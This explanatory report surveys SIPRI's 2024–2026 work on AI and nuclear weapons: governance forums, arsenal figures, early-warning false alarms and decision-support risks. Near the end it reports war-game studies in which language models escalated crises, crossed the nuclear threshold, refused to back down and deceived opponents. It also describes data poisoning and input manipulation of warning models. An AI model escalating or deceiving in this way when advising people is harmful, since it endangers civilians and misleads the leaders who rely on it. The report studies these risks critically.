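# SIPRI's proposals since 2023 for governing AI and nuclear weapons

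## SIPRI's work on AI and nuclear weapons since 2023, and the terms it uses

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) is an independent institute in Sweden, founded in 1966, that studies armed conflict, weapons, arms control and disarmament. It is best known for its statistics on warheads, military spending and the arms trade. More recently, it has added programmes on subjects including artificial intelligence (AI), cyberspace and outer space.

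Since September 2024, SIPRI researchers have published papers on the effects of using AI in nuclear forces and what governments could do about them. They call the subject the AI–nuclear nexus. The term covers nuclear weapons, the systems for commanding them, and the conventional forces that could threaten either. Most of the work concerns software that sorts radar returns, picks out targets or drafts options for a commander, and that could mislead the people who still make the decision. Machines that launch missiles by themselves are a smaller concern. Governments have agreed on little except that humans should keep control over the use of nuclear weapons, and they have not agreed on what that requires in practice.

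### The papers, their authors and their funders

The series began in September 2024 with *Nuclear Weapons and Artificial Intelligence* by Vladislav Chernavskikh, who works in SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme and is an author of all four papers in the main series. He examines how much use nuclear-armed states could realistically make of AI in their nuclear forces. He weighs its military appeal against obstacles that could slow its adoption: unreliable output, vulnerability to cyberattack, a shortage of good data, and inadequate hardware or national industry.

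In March 2025, SIPRI published *Advancing Governance at the Nexus of Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons*, by Fei Su of the China and Asia Security Programme, Chernavskikh, and Wilfred Wan, who directs the Weapons of Mass Destruction Programme. They asked whether the rules that states have begun to draft for military AI in general could also apply to nuclear forces. They concluded that many of the measures could, but only after adaptation, and that no framework existed for AI in nuclear forces specifically.

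Chernavskikh wrote the next paper, *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk*, with Jules Palayer, then a researcher in the Governance of AI Programme. SIPRI published it in June 2025. They examine whether military AI outside nuclear weapon systems creates new risks of nuclear escalation, worsens existing ones, or changes the nature of escalation. They present the paper as a first step towards answering these questions.

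SIPRI published its fullest statement, *Pragmatic Approaches to Governance at the Artificial Intelligence–Nuclear Nexus*, in October 2025. In it, Su, Wan and colleagues (2025) asked where states already see the same risks, and how to turn the general principle of human control into something officials and engineers can apply. Their co-authors were Chernavskikh and Lora Saalman, an associate senior fellow who used to run SIPRI's China and Global Security Programme.

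The German Federal Foreign Office paid for the March and October papers and for a workshop on 16–17 June 2025, where SIPRI researchers and outside experts discussed "priorities" at the nexus of AI and nuclear weapons. SIPRI's Weapons of Mass Destruction and Governance of AI programmes led the sessions. Participants worked on how to define red lines, meaning uses of AI that states would agree to rule out. They also discussed transparency and confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as notifications or hotlines, that make rivals less likely to misread each other. The Carnegie Corporation of New York, a private foundation, funded the June paper and had also funded the two-year project behind SIPRI's 2020 report on the subject.

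In February 2026, SIPRI (2026) announced *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, a survey of how far the three countries have brought AI into their nuclear forces. The institute intends the survey as a baseline for talks on confidence-building. Later that year, SIPRI's *Building on progress in China–USA talks on AI* (2026) discussed that September's presidential summit and offered recommendations for the dialogue to follow. The institute's annual Yearbook also has a chapter on AI and international security, most recently in the edition that SIPRI (2026) launched on 8 June.

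These publications do not state official SIPRI positions. The institute's Governing Board disclaims responsibility for the views in them, and Chernavskikh and Palayer take sole responsibility for theirs.

SIPRI also relies on open sources, and Su and colleagues built their report from official statements, policy documents and scholarly writing. This is a bigger limitation here than in most fields because governments keep their nuclear command systems secret, some more than others. The 2026 survey found that the United States has historically published a great deal about its system, while China and India have released little about theirs. The October report therefore draws mostly on official documents for the United States, largely on retired officers and academics for India, and partly on studies by Western institutes for Russia. At one point Su and colleagues also relay private remarks by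 unnamed officials of non-nuclear-armed states. The country comparisons are best read as comparisons of what each state lets people see, and they can't show what software runs in a command post.

### The nine nuclear-armed states

Nine states have nuclear weapons. The 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) recognizes five of them as nuclear weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. These five are called the P5 because they are also the permanent members of the United Nations Security Council. The other four, India, Israel, North Korea and Pakistan, are outside the treaty, and Israel does not officially acknowledge its arsenal. Every other country counts as non-nuclear-armed, although some, including most NATO members, rely on an ally's nuclear weapons for protection.

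The distinction determines which states are included. Talks among the P5 or among NPT members leave out four of the nine nuclear-armed states. According to SIPRI's March 2025 paper, the five may also balk at limits agreed in such a forum, since those limits would not bind the other four. India and Pakistan are the obvious gap, as they are neighbours, missiles between them would take little time to arrive, and they fought each other in May 2025.

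### Second strike, counterforce and strategic stability

Nuclear deterrence depends on a threat to retaliate, which is credible only if some weapons would survive an attack. A second-strike capability is the ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. States protect theirs by hiding missiles in submarines, moving them on trucks, or building more silos than an enemy could expect to hit.

Counterforce, the opposite effort, means targeting an adversary's military assets, here above all its nuclear forces and the command posts that would order retaliation. A precise conventional missile can serve as a counterforce weapon, and sometimes a cyberattack can too, which is why SIPRI writes so much about forces that have no nuclear role of their own.

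AI matters here because it is good at searching for hidden weapons. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a state has 20 mobile launchers and expects an attacker to find and destroy half of them. The remaining ten are enough to make the attacker hesitate. If better analysis of satellite images lets the attacker destroy 95 per cent, only one remains. A state with 400 launchers would still have 20 at the same rate, which is why the fear is greatest for states with small arsenals. In SIPRI's June 2025 paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer similarly expect large and varied arsenals to stay relatively secure in the near term, but think smaller ones may become more vulnerable. They give India, North Korea and Pakistan as examples of states with smaller, less diverse forces.

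A state in that position is tempted to fire early in a crisis, before it loses its weapons, or to build more of them in peacetime. Su and colleagues define strategic stability as the absence of any incentive to use nuclear weapons first (crisis stability) or to build up a nuclear force (arms race stability). The June paper's definition covers only crisis stability. So if worry about AI leads a government to dig new silos but never tempts it to strike first, strategic stability is damaged under Su and colleagues' October definition but not under the June one.

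A state can also protect its second-strike force without building anything, by changing when it fires. Under a launch-on-warning posture, a state launches as soon as its sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. The US departments of Defense and State tend to use the term "launch under attack" instead. Su and colleagues find that term misleading for the US case, since the missiles would leave before anything had detonated. The posture saves the missiles from destruction on the ground, but it relies heavily on the sensors and on any software that interprets their data.

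### NC3 and the places where AI can enter

That software is part of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), the people and systems that warn of an attack, support the decision and transmit the order. Governments define NC3 differently. According to Su and colleagues, the Chinese usage refers mainly to software and applications for technical command-and-control systems. The US definition is much broader and includes the infrastructure for situational awareness, planning and decision making, as well as the direction and management of the forces. The systems share the purpose of giving leaders timely warning and letting them carry out their nuclear plans.

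Debate about AI in NC3 has centred on three functions. Strategic warning means detecting an attack. Satellites, radars and other sensors produce far more data than people can read in a few minutes, and AI could sort it faster, which might give leaders more time to think. Targeting, which specialists call adaptive targeting, means finding and tracking a target and guiding a weapon to it. Decision support, the least visible of the three, means collecting information, analysing it and passing it on, sometimes with a recommendation.

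Chernavskikh and Palayer sort decision-support systems by what they produce. A descriptive system organizes the facts, for example as a map of an enemy's deployments. A predictive one estimates what will happen next, and a prescriptive one suggests what to do. They point out that even a system that recommends nothing can push a decision maker towards an escalatory conclusion by the way it presents information.

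Opacity and automation bias are among the weaknesses of current AI that come up throughout the series. Modern systems mostly use machine learning, deriving patterns from data instead of following rules that a programmer wrote. It is often hard to reconstruct why they gave a particular answer, and this opacity is known as the "black box" problem. Automation bias is the tendency of users to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, which is harder to resist when they are in a hurry.

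The remaining obstacle is a shortage of data, because the world has seen few nuclear crises for a system to learn from. Su and colleagues write that the shortage compels reliance on large language models, the systems behind today's chatbots, which are trained on huge quantities of text. "Compels" seems too strong, because a state can also decide to leave AI out of that part of the job. But the shortage is real, and it differs from most of the other obstacles that Chernavskikh listed in 2024. Better engineering may make output more reliable, but it cannot create the missing historical data.

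SIPRI's June paper identifies two places besides NC3 where AI can raise the risk of escalation. The first is in the vehicles that deliver nuclear weapons, such as Russia's Poseidon, a nuclear-armed underwater drone that will reportedly operate autonomously once deployed. The second is in systems with no nuclear function, which matter because nuclear and conventional forces often share equipment. The United States uses the same early-warning satellites to detect nuclear and non-nuclear attacks, and Russia's Iskander launcher fires missiles that may carry a nuclear or conventional warhead. Analysts call this sharing entanglement, and it can make an attack on a conventional target look to the victim like the start of a nuclear war.

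### What SIPRI means by "pragmatic"

In the October report, "pragmatic" mainly refers to a way of asking questions. Su and colleagues argue that each country has its own understanding of human control. One may equate it with a human in the loop, which usually means that a person must approve an action before the system takes it. Another may settle for a human on the loop, who supervises the system and can step in. Su and colleagues go through what officials and experts in each country have said and try to establish which systems they had in mind, rather than offer a definition for nine governments to sign. The two meanings of NC3 show why this is useful. A joint promise to keep humans in control of "NC3" might cover some software for Beijing and an entire infrastructure for Washington, so both governments could keep it while doing quite different things.

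The word also implies a preference for starting soon, with modest steps in existing forums. Su and colleagues recommend two forums for the near term: the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), held since 2023, and the working groups of Creating an Environment for Nuclear Disarmament (CEND), an informal initiative launched by the United States. CEND has the advantage of including nuclear-armed states both inside and outside the NPT. They consider a new forum just for AI and nuclear weapons unrealistic, given how little the nuclear-armed states trust one another and how unequal their technology is. Seven months earlier, three of the same four authors had written in SIPRI's March paper that a standalone platform could ultimately be a valuable step. The two statements are compatible, since a forum can be valuable without being feasible, but expectations had clearly fallen.

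The March paper concludes that, in the short to medium term, nuclear-armed states will accept only multilateral rules that lower the chance of misperception and miscalculation without requiring fundamental change in their behaviour, weapons or strategies. It acknowledges that some non-nuclear-armed states dislike this approach because they see talk of risk reduction as a way of making the possession of nuclear weapons seem normal, at the expense of disarmament.

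The label also fits some proposals better than others. Su and colleagues' example of a "concrete and easily achievable goal" is an international ban on autonomous nuclear weapon systems, possibly extended to every platform that can carry either nuclear or conventional arms. They argue for acting before such a system enters service, and they believe none has yet. That is a good reason to want the ban early, but it does not seem easy to achieve, because Russia is developing Poseidon and is among the states that would have to consent.

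## The Yearbook's case that AI feeds a new nuclear arms race

Each January SIPRI estimates how many nuclear warheads the nine nuclear-armed states hold, and publishes the figures in that year's Yearbook. The latest estimate, for January 2026, is 12,187, which is 54 fewer than a year earlier. The total fell only because Russia and the United States are still dismantling retired warheads, and the number available for use rose. The figures below come from SIPRI (2025) and SIPRI (2026), the summaries of the two most recent Yearbooks.

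| Warheads (estimates) | January 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Total inventory, including retired warheads | 12,241 | 12,187 |
| Military stockpiles | 9,614 | 9,745 |
| Deployed on missiles or at operational bases | 3,912 | 4,012 |
| On high alert | about 2,100 | 2,100–2,200 |
| China's arsenal | 600 | 620 |

Military stockpiles grew by 131 warheads between the two counts. Russia accounts for 91 of them, China for 20, and India and North Korea for 10 each. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026), the press release for the latest Yearbook, describes the Russian and US stockpiles as relatively stable, so Russia's increase does not indicate a surge. Because SIPRI also revises its estimates every year, a difference between two editions can reflect new weapons or a better estimate of old ones.

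China is the clearer case of growth. SIPRI estimated that China had 500 warheads at the start of 2024 and up to 600 a year later. In his introduction to the 2025 Yearbook, *International stability, human security and the nuclear challenge*, SIPRI's then director Dan Smith (2025) calculated that China and India together had added 108 warheads in a year, about 1 per cent of the world's military stockpiles. The estimate for China rose by only 20 during 2025, though SIPRI still describes China's expansion as the fastest of any country. By January 2026 China had loaded hundreds of missiles into three large silo fields in the north and was finishing another 30 silos in mountainous areas further east. Even with 1,000 warheads in 2030, it would have only about a quarter as many as Russia or the United States has stockpiled today.

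The other eight states are modernizing too. The US programme is running late and its cost is rising. Russia's new Sarmat intercontinental missile failed another test in 2025. The United Kingdom expects its stockpile to grow and plans to buy 12 F-35A aircraft that can carry US nuclear bombs. In March 2026 President Emmanuel Macron announced that he had ordered an increase in French warheads. India is working on missiles that can reach all of China, and North Korea is working on missiles that manoeuvre to evade defences. Pakistan is accumulating fissile material, and Israel has stepped up construction near Dimona that may be linked to its arsenal. SIPRI expects the number of warheads worldwide to start rising in the coming years because dismantlement is slowing and new deployments are accelerating.

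### Smith's argument that counting no longer suffices

Smith believed that a new arms race was beginning. Who is ahead, he wrote, would be "even more elusive and intangible" than in the last one, so treaties that mainly limit numbers of weapons would not be enough. SIPRI's *Nuclear risks grow as new arms race looms* (2025), the release that quoted him, listed AI, cyber capabilities, space assets, missile defence and quantum technology among the things changing nuclear deterrence.

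Suppose two rivals have 1,000 warheads each. A treaty can hold them to that number, and inspectors can verify it. One of them then develops software that finds the other's launchers far more reliably. Both still have 1,000 warheads, but one arsenal has become much easier to destroy. Satellite photographs of silos don't reveal this software, and neither government can be sure how well the other's works. The problem is partly old, which fits Smith's "even more". Quieter submarines and more accurate missiles also shifted the balance during the cold war without changing the number of warheads.

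AI plays a fairly small part in this argument. SIPRI named missile defence and the use of quantum technology at sea as threats to the survival of nuclear forces. It linked AI to a different danger, that faster decisions in a crisis could lead to nuclear war through misunderstanding or accident. The Yearbook summary identifies cyberspace, outer space and ocean space as the main areas of competition.

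Smith was also writing while one treaty with numerical limits, New START, was still in force. Russia and the United States had agreed it in 2010 to limit their strategic nuclear forces, and Presidents Joe Biden and Vladimir Putin extended it by five years in 2021. Putin suspended Russia's participation in February 2023, although he said Russia would respect the numerical limits. The treaty expired in February 2026 without a successor. Technology had little to do with this. Smith recounts that neither side showed any wish to renew the treaty. President Donald Trump had called it "one-sided", and he wants China to join any future agreement.

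A three-way treaty would be hard to design even without AI. Smith expects the United States to refuse an arsenal much smaller than those of Russia and China combined. He expects Russia and China to refuse to be counted as one side, and each to reject a total much smaller than the American one. If every side insisted on strict parity, these demands would contradict each other, because Russia and China would together have twice as many warheads as the United States. An agreement would depend on how much smaller an arsenal each country would accept. Smith adds that Russia might then want to include British and French weapons, and China might want to include India's, which would bring in Pakistan's.

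It is getting harder to tell who is ahead, as Smith predicted, but much of the reason is ordinary government secrecy. The United Kingdom decided in 2021 to stop publishing the size of its arsenal, and France announced the same policy in March 2026. SIPRI finds that nuclear-armed states have become more secretive in general, partly because treaties such as New START no longer oblige them to share information.

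AI is less prominent as a nuclear danger in SIPRI's launch material for the 2026 Yearbook. Karim Haggag, the current director, attributes the growing dangers to advances in weapon technology, the breakdown of arms control and geopolitical tension, among other factors. He does not single out AI, which appears in the press release only in the title of a sample chapter. SIPRI's summary of that chapter covers autonomous weapons, decision-support software, civilian AI and United Nations talks, but does not mention nuclear weapons. Its summary on nuclear forces highlights two especially destabilizing trends: the growing overlap between nuclear and conventional missiles, and the spread of missiles that carry several independently aimed warheads.

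### From better tracking to more missiles

The October 2025 report by Su and colleagues has the most detailed account of how AI could drive an arms race. They suggest a state that fears AI will expose its hidden weapons could dig more silos, make more of its missiles mobile, or adopt launch on warning.

The Yearbook's main example for submarines is a May 2024 report from Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, a US government laboratory that works on nuclear weapons. In it, R. Christenson warned that breakthroughs in anti-submarine warfare threatened the submarines that carry US nuclear missiles. AI was one contributor to these breakthroughs, along with quantum computing, advanced sensing and autonomous systems. Christenson proposed supplementing the submarines with intercontinental missiles that can move by road.

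An American analyst wants road-mobile missiles because submarines may become easier to find, but Chinese analysts worry that the mobile missiles already deployed may become easier to find too. In 2018 Chen Qi and Zhu Rongsheng wrote, in a report for Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, that China and Russia increasingly feared improvements in tracking mobile missile launchers. "Once it reaches maturity", they warned, the technology would threaten both countries' ability to retaliate. A committee of the British House of Lords accepted in 2023 that AI could threaten second-strike forces. But these are warnings about the future, and Su and colleagues give no example of an AI system that has tracked a hostile submarine or a mobile nuclear launcher.

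R. Sharma doubts that AI will undermine nuclear deterrence, writing in the title of a 2025 article for the US Army's *Countering WMD Journal* that "History tells us that's unlikely". Su and colleagues cite the article in a note on Russia's launch posture but do not address its argument in their chapter on risks.

A good general reason for doubt is that an attacker hoping to escape retaliation must destroy almost everything. Suppose AI gives the attacker a 95 per cent chance of finding and destroying each launcher, independently of the others. The chance of destroying all of them is then 0.95^20, or about 36 per cent, for 20 launchers, and 0.95^100, or about 0.6 per cent, for 100. To have a 90 per cent chance of destroying even 20, the attacker would need a success rate of about 99.5 per cent against each one. Submarines are harder still to find, because software can only analyse what sensors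 pick up, and seawater blocks radar and most light. The defender can also use AI, for example to plan less predictable patrols.

The weak point in this calculation is its assumption that launchers would be lost independently. A sensor that could detect the wake of one submarine might work against every submarine of the same type, so a navy could lose its whole hidden force to a single discovery. In that case the chance of losing everything might be close to 95 per cent however many submarines it had. The navy cannot inspect the attacker's software to check for this risk, and it has to plan decades ahead. Even if losses were independent, a 36 per cent chance of losing all its launchers would do little to reassure a government with 20 of them. The sceptics' case is therefore stronger for large, varied arsenals than for small ones, and stronger on what AI can do than on what governments might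 fear.

### Silos and launch on warning

China's new silos fit the theory, though rather awkwardly, because silos cannot be hidden and protect their missiles only by being numerous. By January 2025 China had finished or nearly finished about 350 new silos, according to SIPRI. An attacker aiming two warheads at each would need 700, about 40 per cent of the 1,770 the United States has deployed. A government that expected its mobile launchers to become easy to find might well put missiles in silos instead. But a government that worried about US missile defences, or wanted as many intercontinental missiles as its rivals, might also build silos, and they would look the same from above.

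Silos also give a state a reason to adopt launch on warning, because the missiles inside cannot be hidden or moved. The US version, which officials tend to call "launch under attack", depends on warning from several independent sensors. Outside analysts have applied both terms to Russia. The United States has claimed that China may be moving towards launch on warning, and cites the silos as evidence. Yang Chengjun, a retired senior colonel in China's missile force, wrote in 2020 that China could react "within a few minutes" and retaliate before an enemy's nuclear weapons landed.

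A country cannot launch on warning without good early warning. Su and colleagues describe China's growing network of satellites, over-the-horizon radars, and other radars for detecting stealth aircraft and low-flying cruise missiles. They also report claims that India is building up a launch-on-warning capability. India has put its Agni ballistic missiles in canisters, which allows crews to keep the warheads attached, and it has reportedly negotiated with Russia to buy a long-range warning radar. Both China and India say they would never use nuclear weapons first, but launching on a correct warning would still count as retaliation.

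SIPRI's warhead figures suggest that China is still far from keeping its whole force ready for this. A missile must already carry a warhead to be of use when a warning comes, and SIPRI lists only 34 of China's 620 warheads as deployed, ten more than a year earlier. If Beijing does adopt the posture for its new silos, the number deployed should rise sharply.

### How much of the build-up AI explains

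Su and colleagues acknowledge that AI has "not yet been directly associated" with efforts to build the early-warning systems that a launch-on-warning posture requires, although numerous nuclear-armed states have explored using it there. This point covers only AI in a state's own radars and command posts, and leaves open whether fear of an opponent's AI makes launch on warning more attractive. Their evidence for that second claim is what experts have written about possible dangers. They do not show that any government adopted the posture, or dug a silo, because of AI.

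Elsewhere, Su and colleagues make the much stronger claim that nearly all nuclear-armed states are modernizing their arsenals, "driven in large part by emerging technologies such as AI". They cite the 2025 Yearbook's chapter on nuclear forces, but SIPRI's summary of that chapter does not mention AI.

Su and colleagues come closest to a specific case with Pakistan, which is developing multiple warheads for its medium-range missiles. Relying on analysts' commentary, they present this as partly a response to Indian missile defences that incorporate AI. This mechanism differs from the one about hidden launchers, and better missile defences would give Pakistan a reason to add warheads even if they used no AI. An even weaker example is the US withdrawal of new AI restrictions in 2025, which they suggest showed a fear of falling behind China. The rule governed exports of chips and AI models, and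 they accept that its withdrawal does not necessarily affect US nuclear forces.

A conventional attack provides better evidence that AI can put nuclear forces at risk. On 1 June 2025 Ukraine attacked several Russian airbases with more than 100 drones that it had smuggled into the country over several months. According to SIPRI, the attack reportedly damaged 41 aircraft, including around a third of Russia's nuclear-capable bombers. Su and colleagues say that Ukraine's AI-guided drones damaged bombers. The attack forced Russia to disperse the aircraft, so a threat to nuclear forces did change how a state handled them. But the bombers were at known bases, so AI may have helped the drones hit their targets without solving the harder problem of finding hidden targets. SIPRI does not report that Russia responded by building more nuclear weapons.

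The Yearbooks give many reasons for the build-up besides AI. Americans who want more deployed warheads point to China's expansion, and India is increasingly developing its programme with China in mind. Several European governments want nuclear cooperation with France and the United Kingdom to supplement their reliance on US weapons. The British plan to buy F-35As is part of joining NATO's nuclear-sharing arrangements and has no obvious connection to AI.

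Russia's likely next step is particularly hard to explain as a response to better tracking. SIPRI expects Russian deployments to rise mainly because modernized missiles will carry more warheads each. If Moscow's chief fear were that AI would find its launchers, it would have reason to spread its warheads across more missiles, since destroying one heavily loaded missile eliminates several warheads. A simpler explanation is that Russia can load more warheads onto its missiles and, now that New START has expired, no treaty limits how many it deploys.

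## How SIPRI thinks AI could lead to nuclear use

Most of SIPRI's writing on AI is about decisions in a crisis, when a government may have only minutes to act. In the June 2025 paper, Chernavskikh and Palayer describe nuclear escalation as a conventional conflict that grows until it crosses a line that at least one side considers critical, and ends with the use of nuclear weapons. Escalation is deliberate when a state intends it, for example by striking first because it thinks a nuclear attack is imminent. It is inadvertent when a state does not expect its action to escalate the conflict, usually because it has misjudged where its rival's line is. It is accidental when it results from a mistake or an unauthorized action.

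Real events can fit more than one of these definitions. If a president orders retaliation because a faulty sensor reported an attack, the retaliation is deliberate but results from an accident. AI could contribute to nuclear use through errors in nuclear warning systems, through the advice it gives commanders in a conventional war, or through conventional weapons that threaten nuclear forces.

### False alarms and missed attacks

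Su and colleagues worry that a warning system could report an attack that isn't happening or miss a real one. They think the fear of missing a fast or stealthy strike could push states to add AI to their warning systems sooner and more widely. A detector that responds to fainter signals will catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms.

The usual precedent is an incident on the night of 26 September 1983, when the Soviet Union's partly automated satellite warning system, Oko, reported that the United States had launched intercontinental missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, judged it a false alarm and did not pass it on as an attack. He later explained that Oko had reported only five missiles, and nobody would start a nuclear war with so few. Chernavskikh and Palayer use the case to show what human judgement can add, since AI cannot, at least for now, exercise doubt or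 weigh the moral consequences of escalation. But Oko did not use machine learning, so the case is evidence about automation and new, poorly tested equipment rather than about machine learning. It is also weak evidence of how often other officers would have made the same choice.

Petrov's scepticism was also statistically sound. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a sensor system assesses 10,000 ambiguous events a year, such as space launches, missile tests and odd reflections, and misclassifies 1 in 100,000 of them as an attack. Suppose also that the chance of a real attack in any year is 1 in 1,000, and that the system would detect it 99 per cent of the time.

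- False alarms per year: 10,000 × 0.00001 = 0.1
- Real alarms per year: 0.001 × 0.99 = 0.00099
- Share of alarms that are real: 0.00099 ÷ (0.1 + 0.00099) = 0.0098, or about 1 per cent

This system raises a false alarm only once a decade, yet about 99 of every 100 alarms are false, because real attacks are so much rarer than ambiguous events. An officer who had heard that the system judges harmless events correctly 99.999 per cent of the time might easily assume that almost every alarm is real. Even if better software cut the number of false alarms to a tenth, only about 9 per cent of alarms would be real. For an alarm to be as likely real as false, the system could misjudge no more than about 1 harmless event in 10 million.

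A second system would help much more. If it had the same error rates and made its mistakes independently, about 99.9 per cent of the alarms that both systems raised would be real. But two models trained on the same data, or receiving images from the same satellite, may well make the same mistake.

If a crisis leads officials to believe that the chance of an attack this year is 1 in 10, the same alarm from a single system has about a 50 per cent chance of being real, and they may be right to take it more seriously. However, a crisis also brings more exercises, flights and missile tests, which the system could mistake for an attack. The chance that an alarm is real depends heavily on how likely an attack was beforehand. Officials have to make a political judgement about that likelihood because sensors cannot measure it.

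### Missing data, poisoned data and operators who trust too much

These error rates are hard to know because there is little data on nuclear crises. Software can learn what a missile launch looks like from the many that militaries have recorded. But militaries have no recordings of a large nuclear attack, so a claim that a system would detect one 99 per cent of the time has to rest on tests and simulations.

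An adversary could also use data poisoning, corrupting the training data so that the finished model makes errors, perhaps only in circumstances the attacker has chosen. Su and colleagues warn that the opacity of these models could hide the damage until the model contributes to a dangerous decision. Chernavskikh's 2024 paper also covers input manipulation, in which the attacker feeds deceptive data to the finished model while it is running. Defences exist, but strengthening a model against such attacks often makes it worse at detecting new kinds of threat. This is a poor trade-off for a warning system, because its most important job is to recognize threats it has never seen.

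Operators may trust an opaque AI system too little or too much. Lu Chuanying, a Chinese specialist in cyberspace governance cited by Su and colleagues, expects people to doubt such a system's decisions during an emergency. An operator who does so may dismiss correct intelligence. Automation bias would instead lead operators to accept the system's decisions too readily, and they might help to escalate a conflict without checking faulty intelligence.

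Automation bias is an old military problem, as Chernavskikh and Palayer illustrate by citing a study of the US Patriot air-defence system. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18. Machine learning could make such errors harder to catch because its reasoning is harder to follow. But Chernavskikh and Palayer accept that even users who fully understand a system's logic may lack the time to check its output, so more explainable software would solve only part of the problem.

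### Advice that pushes leaders towards acting

Armed forces can buy AI decision-support software for conventional war without anyone thinking of it as nuclear. The software might combine drone footage, intercepted messages and satellite images into an account of the enemy's movements. A commander uses that account, and a summary reaches the president or prime minister. If that leader later has to decide whether to use nuclear weapons, the software may already have shaped much of what they believe about the war, even if the nuclear command system contains no AI.

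According to Chernavskikh and Palayer, the main danger is that AI makes it harder for people to exercise judgement, even when they remain part of the process. For example, a system that answers fluently in ordinary language may seem more capable than it is.

SIPRI's researchers think AI is better at solving puzzles than mysteries. Predicting where a ballistic missile will land is a puzzle, because physics determines the answer. Whether an army massing at a border is about to attack or is bluffing is a mystery, because the answer depends on intentions, which may change. Nuclear deterrence relies mostly on judgements about intentions. If a system has correctly predicted where a hundred missiles would land, people may therefore trust it too much when it assesses an enemy's resolve.

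SIPRI researchers Su and colleagues note that faster processing could give leaders more time to respond, while Chernavskikh and Palayer, also at SIPRI, stress that AI could shorten that time. Both could happen. A government that analyses its radar data five minutes sooner gains five minutes to respond, but loses them if its rival uses AI to act five minutes faster.

The risk also varies by country. Russia and the United States keep some nuclear forces ready to launch within minutes, so a hurried mistake could quickly become irreversible. China and India usually store warheads apart from their launchers in peacetime, which leaves more time to notice an error. In France, Russia and the United States, one leader can order a nuclear strike alone, so fewer people could catch a misleading briefing than in China, which may require a collective decision.

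### What language models do in war games

SIPRI's evidence that AI might favour escalation comes largely from simulations. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues tested five language models, including GPT-4. In each game, the same model played eight fictional countries over 14 simulated days, choosing from 27 actions ranging from negotiation to a nuclear strike. All five models escalated, often in ways that were hard to predict. They tended to start arms races and in rare cases used nuclear weapons.

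SIPRI's papers rely rather heavily on this study. Su and colleagues write that "multiple studies and war games" have found that language models can contribute to escalation, but cite only Rivera and colleagues. Chernavskikh and Palayer cite the same study as finding that models often chose more escalatory options than human participants, but language models played every country, so there were no human participants.

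In 2024, Max Lamparth and colleagues compared language models' responses with those of 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. According to the summary in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026), the models' responses could be more aggressive than the experts' and changed significantly with the scenario. SIPRI's general point therefore still holds, but a different experiment supports it.

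Newer models are not reliably more restrained. In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play opposing leaders in nuclear crises lasting more than 300 turns in total. All three readily crossed the nuclear threshold, though all-out strategic attacks were rare. The models responded to threats with counter-escalation more often than compliance. No model chose to accommodate its opponent or withdraw, even under acute pressure. At most, they reduced the level of violence.

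Deterrence assumes that a credible threat makes an opponent more careful, but in Payne's games, conflict accelerated when both sides found each other's threats highly credible. The models were skilled enough to deceive their opponents and reason about what those opponents were thinking, but this skill does not seem to have made them more restrained.

Payne ran all his simulations in English. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* asks whether the cultural associations of another language could make a model more cautious, and its title suggests Japanese. If so, switching languages might be an easy safeguard, but two allies could also put the same question to the same model in different languages and receive different advice about nuclear war.

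The main objection to these experiments is that they test AI in a role no government is likely to give it. Payne himself made this point, according to Tech Newsday's *AI war games show high rates of nuclear escalation*. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that governments have good reasons never to delegate the launch decision. On that view, the real dangers are arms racing, miscalculation and machine speed, which make people more likely to start a nuclear war. SIPRI's researchers would agree with much of this, because most of their work concerns systems that leave the final decision to people.

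A simulation may also fail to reproduce what makes a nuclear crisis frightening. Tong Zhao, a nuclear policy specialist quoted by Tech Newsday, suggested that models may not understand "stakes" as people do. A model may respond as if the exercise were fiction, where crises usually get worse, or a game to be won. Human players in a war game risk nothing either, so Lamparth and colleagues' comparison with experts, though useful, cannot show what those experts would do in a real crisis.

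The most useful experiment for testing SIPRI's argument would compare the decisions of officers who receive advice from a model with those of officers who don't. The existing games mostly test models as leaders instead of advisers. They give good reason not to assume that a language model will share the human taboo on nuclear weapons, but they are weak evidence of how much a model's advice would influence a real staff.

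### Conventional weapons that can reach nuclear forces

AI in conventional weapons could lead to nuclear use even if it gives no one bad advice. Autonomy can help a missile or drone find its target, keep flying when an enemy jams its communications, and coordinate with others. If the targets include missile launchers, submarines or command posts, the defender may feel pressure to fire early, as it would under any threat to its second-strike force. Chernavskikh and Palayer add that the attacker may become bolder because success looks more likely.

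Governments are paying for tools to find forces hidden at sea and on land. Chernavskikh's 2024 paper describes an underwater threat-detection system that the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit built in a year by putting commercial machine learning into existing underwater drones. Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States are studying how AI could track Chinese submarines faster and more accurately. China has invested in an underwater drone for hunting submarines, and India has planned a fleet of 50 AI-enabled surveillance satellites. These programmes show what governments want, but they are much weaker evidence of whether forces can still hide.

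Entanglement makes inadvertent escalation harder to dismiss. The previous section's calculations concerned an attacker trying to destroy an entire nuclear force, which is very difficult. Inadvertent escalation could start with one successful attack on a satellite, radar or command link that serves both nuclear and conventional forces. The victim could conclude that a nuclear strike was coming, even if the attacker only wanted an advantage in a conventional war. Aircraft that can carry either type of weapon create a similar risk. The United States uses nuclear-capable stealth bombers for conventional attacks on ships, and an opponent who sees one coming cannot tell from its shape what it is carrying.

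Chernavskikh and Palayer give the example of a sophisticated AI-assisted cyberattack on a space system that supports both conventional and nuclear weapons. The victim might respond as though the attacker had targeted its nuclear deterrent. Experts from China and the United States have also discussed a less dramatic case in which spies break into nuclear command networks only to gather information. The victim might find the intruder's software but not be able to tell whether it was meant to read messages or block a launch order.

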